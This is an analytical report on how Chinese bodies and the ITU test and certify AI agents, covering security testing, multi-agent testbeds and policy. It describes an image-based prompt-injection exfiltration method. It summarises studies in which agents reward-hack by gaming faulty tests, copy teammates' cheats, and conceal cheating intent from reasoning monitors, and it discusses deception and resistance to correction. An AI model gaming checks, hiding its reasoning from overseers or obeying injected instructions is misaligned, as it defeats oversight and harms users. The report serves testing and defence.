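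Claims to be the first or only firm to pass are not very informative. SenseTime and TAL both entered new assessments early, so being first depended partly on when CAICT opened them. DingTalk called itself the only certified application of its kind in China when CAICT had just announced the first-round results. 中金在线 calls aiBank's platform the only one in the first batch to pass in its category, which is a smaller achievement if the category is narrow.

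CAICT could reply that a rating can be useful without ranking products. Many buyers want to know whether a product meets a minimum standard, and they may not have the staff to work out what to test. In its 2026 notice, CAICT says the customer-service standard can help buyers choose products and decide whether to accept a finished system. It suggests that buyers ask whether the platform can complete a customer's request and whether people review its work.

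This is a fair point, but it is a better argument for having a standard than for grading products against it. A company buying a customer-service agent could write the relevant requirements into its contract and test the agent against them on its own past cases, even if the product had no rating. It is unclear how many buyers do this, or how many ask for a CAICT rating in their tenders.

A buyer who relies on a rating should at least check which version CAICT tested. TAL's 4+ rating is for version 3.0. A later version could use a different model or different tools, and so might do better or worse on any of the 26 items.

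## Testing for security and for agents that work together

A user can choose not to act on a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent may already have acted by the time the user notices a mistake. For agents, "trustworthy" therefore has to cover what they do with their access to files, accounts and other software.

An agent can cause harm without anyone attacking it. ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* gives the example of a smart-home agent that turns off the refrigerator to save energy and lets the food spoil. Agents can also cause trouble together, for example when traffic-light agents and self-driving cars pursue conflicting goals and make congestion worse. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, listed privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control over an agent's behaviour as risks in its *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application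 and Innovative Development* (2026).

These problems need different tests. Testers have to play the attacker to find exploitable weaknesses. They will find the refrigerator problem only if they check for side effects not covered by the instructions, and the traffic problem only if they test more than one agent together.

### The four kinds of test

CAICT and 360 advise companies to run task, performance, stress and security tests on their agents.

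A task test checks whether an agent understands what the user wants and gets it done. The main measures are the accuracy of its answers and the share of tasks it completes. To limit hallucination, CAICT and 360 suggest having one agent do the work and another verify it, requiring the system to cite its sources, and having a person step in when information is missing.

A performance test measures response time and the number of requests the system can handle when many people use it at once. A stress test goes far beyond the expected load while testers monitor processor and memory use. Limits on steps and time are also part of this testing, because an agent stuck in a loop can waste a lot of computing power even with a single user. Neither test shows much about safety, since an agent can respond quickly while sending private data to a stranger.

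Security tests cover permission control, prompt injection and compliance audits, and check that test data stays separate from other data. CAICT and 360 also want companies to test adversarial robustness, value alignment and the security of outside models and tools. They give no procedure or pass mark for these tests, so a company would have to design its own.

#### Permission control and audit trails

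Permission control limits what an agent can open or change. CAICT and 360 recommend setting permissions by the agent's role or by attributes, which could include the type of data it requests. A tester could give the agent a job that would be easier with a payroll file it isn't permitted to open. A good access system would block the agent from opening the file, but the tester should still record the attempt.

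An audit trail is a record of what the agent did. CAICT and 360 want companies to be able to trace a task from start to finish, and they want the system to stop high-risk actions and hand them to a person. A company could test the record by running the agent in a sandbox and comparing the record with the changes the agent made. If the agent deleted a file and the record does not show it, investigators could not rely on the record after a real accident.

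#### Prompt injection and adversarial robustness

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, so that the agent follows them instead of the user's. ITU mentions a version that steals data through an image. The attacker hides an instruction to put an image in the reply and to include the user's private data in the image's web address. When the user's device loads the image, it sends that address, including the data, to the attacker's server.

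A company can test an agent for data leaks by planting hidden instructions in emails, web pages and documents, then checking whether any data leaves the sandbox. The test needs many versions of the attack, because an agent that ignores one wording may follow another.

Adversarial robustness, a broader quality, is how well the agent copes with any input altered to mislead it. ITU's example is the Dolphin Attack, which uses inaudible signals to take over a voice-controlled system.

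#### Value alignment

Value alignment is the vaguest item on the list. AI safety researchers usually call a system aligned if it pursues the goals its developers or users intend, but in Chinese policy the values are often those of society and the state. In its May 2026 policy on agents, for example, the government calls for their behaviour to comply with the law and "mainstream societal values".

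CAICT and 360 do not define the term, and its two meanings lead to different tests. For example, a test for socially unacceptable text would not catch the agent that turned off the refrigerator.

### Which of these tests CAICT runs

CAICT's own assessment framework, which CAICT and 360 describe straight after their advice to companies, is much less specific about security than that advice. It measures the accuracy and speed of answers, similar to the task and performance tests. It also includes stability, which a stress test could check, and observability, which overlaps with an audit trail. For enterprise agents, it lists security as one part of good service, beside stability, scalability and explainability. It does not mention prompt injection, adversarial robustness or value alignment.

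CAICT's individual assessments may go further. The education standard includes privacy and compliance, the 2026 customer-service scheme covers data security, and Unisound's enterprise agent passed a CAICT security assessment in July 2026. But a pass does not show which attacks the testers tried or how often those attacks succeeded, so a buyer worried about prompt injection would need to ask for those details.

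### The Trustworthy Agent Testbed

In 2025, CAICT released the Trustworthy AI Agent Testbed 1.0 with eight companies, including Huawei, Tencent and 360. The partners presented it at an industry event in Nanjing. According to 360 Tech Engineering, the testbed tests how well agents understand, plan, communicate and carry out tasks, and it should make testing cheaper for companies.

The testbed has three layers: resource allocation, environment construction and task testing. 360 does not explain them, but the names suggest that the first supplies computing power, the second sets up the software and data agents will use, and the third runs the tasks. Besides lowering costs, a shared environment lets agents from rival companies work together before a customer deploys them in the same systems.

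360 counts three test scenarios without naming them, while ITU counts four and names them all. CAICT may have added one after the release, or 360 may have combined two. No description by CAICT itself has come to light, and neither have any results, so the names are the best guide to what each test would check:

- A protocol verification test would check whether agents follow shared communication rules such as MCP and A2A, and whether they reject faulty messages.
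- A benchmark test would give different agents the same tasks so that testers could compare them.
- A collaborative test would give several agents a joint task and check both the handovers and the result.
- A security test would expose agents to attacks, such as one by an agent with a false identity.

Suppose three agents handle a company's application to expand its registered scope of business. The first finds the policy, the second checks whether the company qualifies, and the third files the form. The second agent reports that the company qualifies once it updates its address, but the third acts only on the word "qualifies" and files at once. All three might do well on a benchmark, and their messages might follow the protocol, so testers would find the mistake only by running the agents together.

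CAICT's CTTL Terminal Labs, a finance-authentication alliance and more than 20 companies also released a protocol for links between agents, called Agent Security Link (ASL), which complements MCP and A2A. It covers each agent's identity, the security of the connection, the user's original intent and the limits of an agent's authority. Intent and authority matter most when one agent delegates to another. If a user lets an agent spend up to 500 yuan on a hotel and that agent passes the booking to a second agent, the second should have the same limit. CAICT still plans to develop indicators for evaluating such protocols, so companies can adopt ASL before CAICT has a standard way to rate it.

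### Security standards at the ITU

ITU's security group, Study Group 17, had 25 projects on agents in June 2026, according to ITU's *LS update of SG17 on Agentic AI* (2026). It had started 17 of them that month. Only one, on security requirements for AI systems in general, had moved to the formal approval stage.

The project closest to CAICT's assessments is a technical report on evaluating agent security, which CAICT supports and which is due in December 2027. China Telecom and Vivo proposed it, according to ITU's *Proposal for new work item XSTR.sem-AIA* (2025). ITU justifies the project on the grounds that existing standards describe threats and security requirements, but standardised guidance on evaluating an agent's security is still lacking.

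ITU's *LS on SG17 new work item XSTR.sem-AIA* (2026) describes a planned technical report that will define security indicators for perception and cognition, planning, memory and action, and recommend a test method for each. These four capabilities are nearly the same as those in F.748.46. For memory, a tester might check whether an attacker can plant a false instruction that the agent follows a week later. Organizing tests by capability suits single agents better than groups, because a failure may come from how two agents interact rather than from any one capability of either. As a technical report, the document will offer guidance and set no binding requirements.

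CAICT also supports two ITU projects on agents that work together:

- Ant Group, CAICT and China Telecom proposed X.sr-taimas, on security requirements for multi-agent systems on terminals (devices such as phones), as ITU's *Proposed new work item on X.sr-taimas* (2025) shows. Ant Group comes first in the list of proposers, but ITU does not say who leads the work. The study group accepted the project in December 2025, according to ITU (2025), and was still developing it six months later.
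- China Mobile, CAICT and Ant Group support X.S-AIAI, which covers an agent's calls to other agents and tools. ITU's *Security framework and requirements for invocation by AI agent* gives a target of early 2028.

MIIT supports a more general standard, ITU's *Security requirements and guidelines for Artificial Intelligence agent*, due in March 2027. If ITU keeps to these dates, it will publish the evaluation report before it sets the requirements for agents to call each other securely. The first version of the report may therefore be weakest on groups of agents.

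One of the projects from June 2026, XSTR.magAI-behavior, deals directly with misaligned and unexpected behaviour in systems of one or more agents. It is meant to propose ways of controlling such behaviour, and ITU does not describe it as a test. ITU expects it to draw on system cards, the documents in which AI developers describe their models' abilities and safety tests.

Work on security requirements is also under way in China. ITU reports that MIIT's technical committee on AI has started work on a standard on general security requirements for agents. In April 2026, an industry working group discussed a CAICT draft standard on the security of AI terminals.

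### What the May 2026 policy asks of testing

The Cyberspace Administration, the National Development and Reform Commission and MIIT issued joint guidelines on agents on 8 May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). Under the guidelines, the testing an agent needs will depend on where people use it, as the full translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* shows.

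In sensitive sectors, regulators will decide which uses to allow and can require companies to register their agents, test them and recall faulty ones. For entertainment, office work and other lower-risk uses, the government will rely more on companies' self-assessments and the rules of the platforms that distribute agents. The policy also supports mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, the media and public security. If those standards include tests, testing would become mandatory for suppliers in those fields.

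The policy calls for third-party tests of agents' functions, performance, quality and compliance. It also calls for certification bodies to recognise each other's results and for users to be able to consult those results when choosing an agent. CAICT already offers this kind of service, although the provisions on testing do not name it or any other tester.

The policy's plans for security testing are less advanced, calling only for research into test methods and for efforts to "explore" an evaluation system. CAICT's framework and ITU's standards are also more developed on capability than on security.

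Another provision divides decisions into those only the user may make, those an agent may make with the user's authorisation, and those an agent may make alone. A tester could fairly easily turn this into a test by sorting an agent's possible actions into these groups, then checking whether the agent asks before making a payment and leaves the user's decisions to the user.

Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts think warnings about agents escaping human control are overstated, because people can limit an agent's computing power, credit and permissions, or shut it down. Such limits would stop an agent from spending more than its owner allows, but would do less to stop one that breaks the rules while staying within its permissions.

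### Why agents need testing in groups

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows how much an agent's behaviour can change in a group. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one automatic test was faulty and rejected correct code. An agent could honestly submit the correct code anyway or report the fault, or it could break its instructions and cheat by writing code to pass the faulty test.

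When agents based on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record that showed their teammates' code and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work, although the model and the rule against cheating were the same.

A tester who looked only at single agents could easily miss this. If an agent cheats 7% of the time, there is about a 48% chance (0.93¹⁰) that ten independent trials will show no cheating.

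In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of 172 agents that saw it went on to cheat. Warnings from honest agents worked better, especially when the system had not accepted the cheat. After one warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that the system had not labelled, compared with 82% when the system had labelled it as accepted.

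This bears on CAICT and 360's suggestion that one agent should verify another's work. ITU, by contrast, argues that people cannot trust agents to review their own or other agents' output. Vaid's reviewer was very good at spotting this particular cheat, but other agents could still learn from the work it rejected. A company that uses a verifier should therefore also test what happens to rejected work.

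The results vary by model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems, so the rates could be very different in other work, such as customer service. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread on the first problem but disappeared on the second, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The variation between models is a reason to test, because a buyer cannot assume that a product will behave like either Claude or gpt-5.6-luna.

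No published description of a CAICT test includes a check for cheating that spreads between agents in this way. The testbed's collaborative test would be the natural place for one, but a test that only measured whether the team finished its task could make the problem worse by counting cheats as successes. Protocol and identity checks would not help, because the cheat in Vaid's teams came from a genuine teammate through the proper channel.

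CAICT could adapt the experiment fairly easily. Testers would run an agent alone, then with a record of honest work, and then with a record in which a teammate had broken a rule and the system had accepted the result. They would report how often the agent broke the rule in each case. For a bank's agent, the second record might show a teammate that skipped an identity check to close cases faster.

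### Deception and resistance to correction

CAICT's published framework and TAL's list of test items also leave out deception, where an agent misleads people about what it has done or intends to do, and resistance to correction, where an agent works around an attempt to stop or change it.

Some existing methods would detect part of the first problem. A sandbox can show that an agent's report of its work was false, but not whether the agent made a mistake or deliberately misled the testers. To help tell which, testers could vary the reward for honesty. If false reports became more common when admitting failure lowered the agent's score, a mistake would be a less likely explanation.

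Testers also need to be careful about relying on an agent's written reasoning. Vaid describes research by Baker and colleagues in which developers trained agents with a monitor that read the agents' reasoning and penalised signs of cheating. Under strong training pressure, the agents kept cheating but stopped revealing their intentions in their reasoning. An audit trail should therefore record an agent's actions independently of the agent's account of them.

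CAICT and 360's advice on human takeover is a useful start for testing whether agents resist correction. But if an agent has no reason to continue, stopping it shows only that the stop control works. A harder test would interrupt the agent just before it reached its goal and check whether it took any further steps. If the agent had already passed part of the job to other agents, testers would also need to check that those agents stopped.
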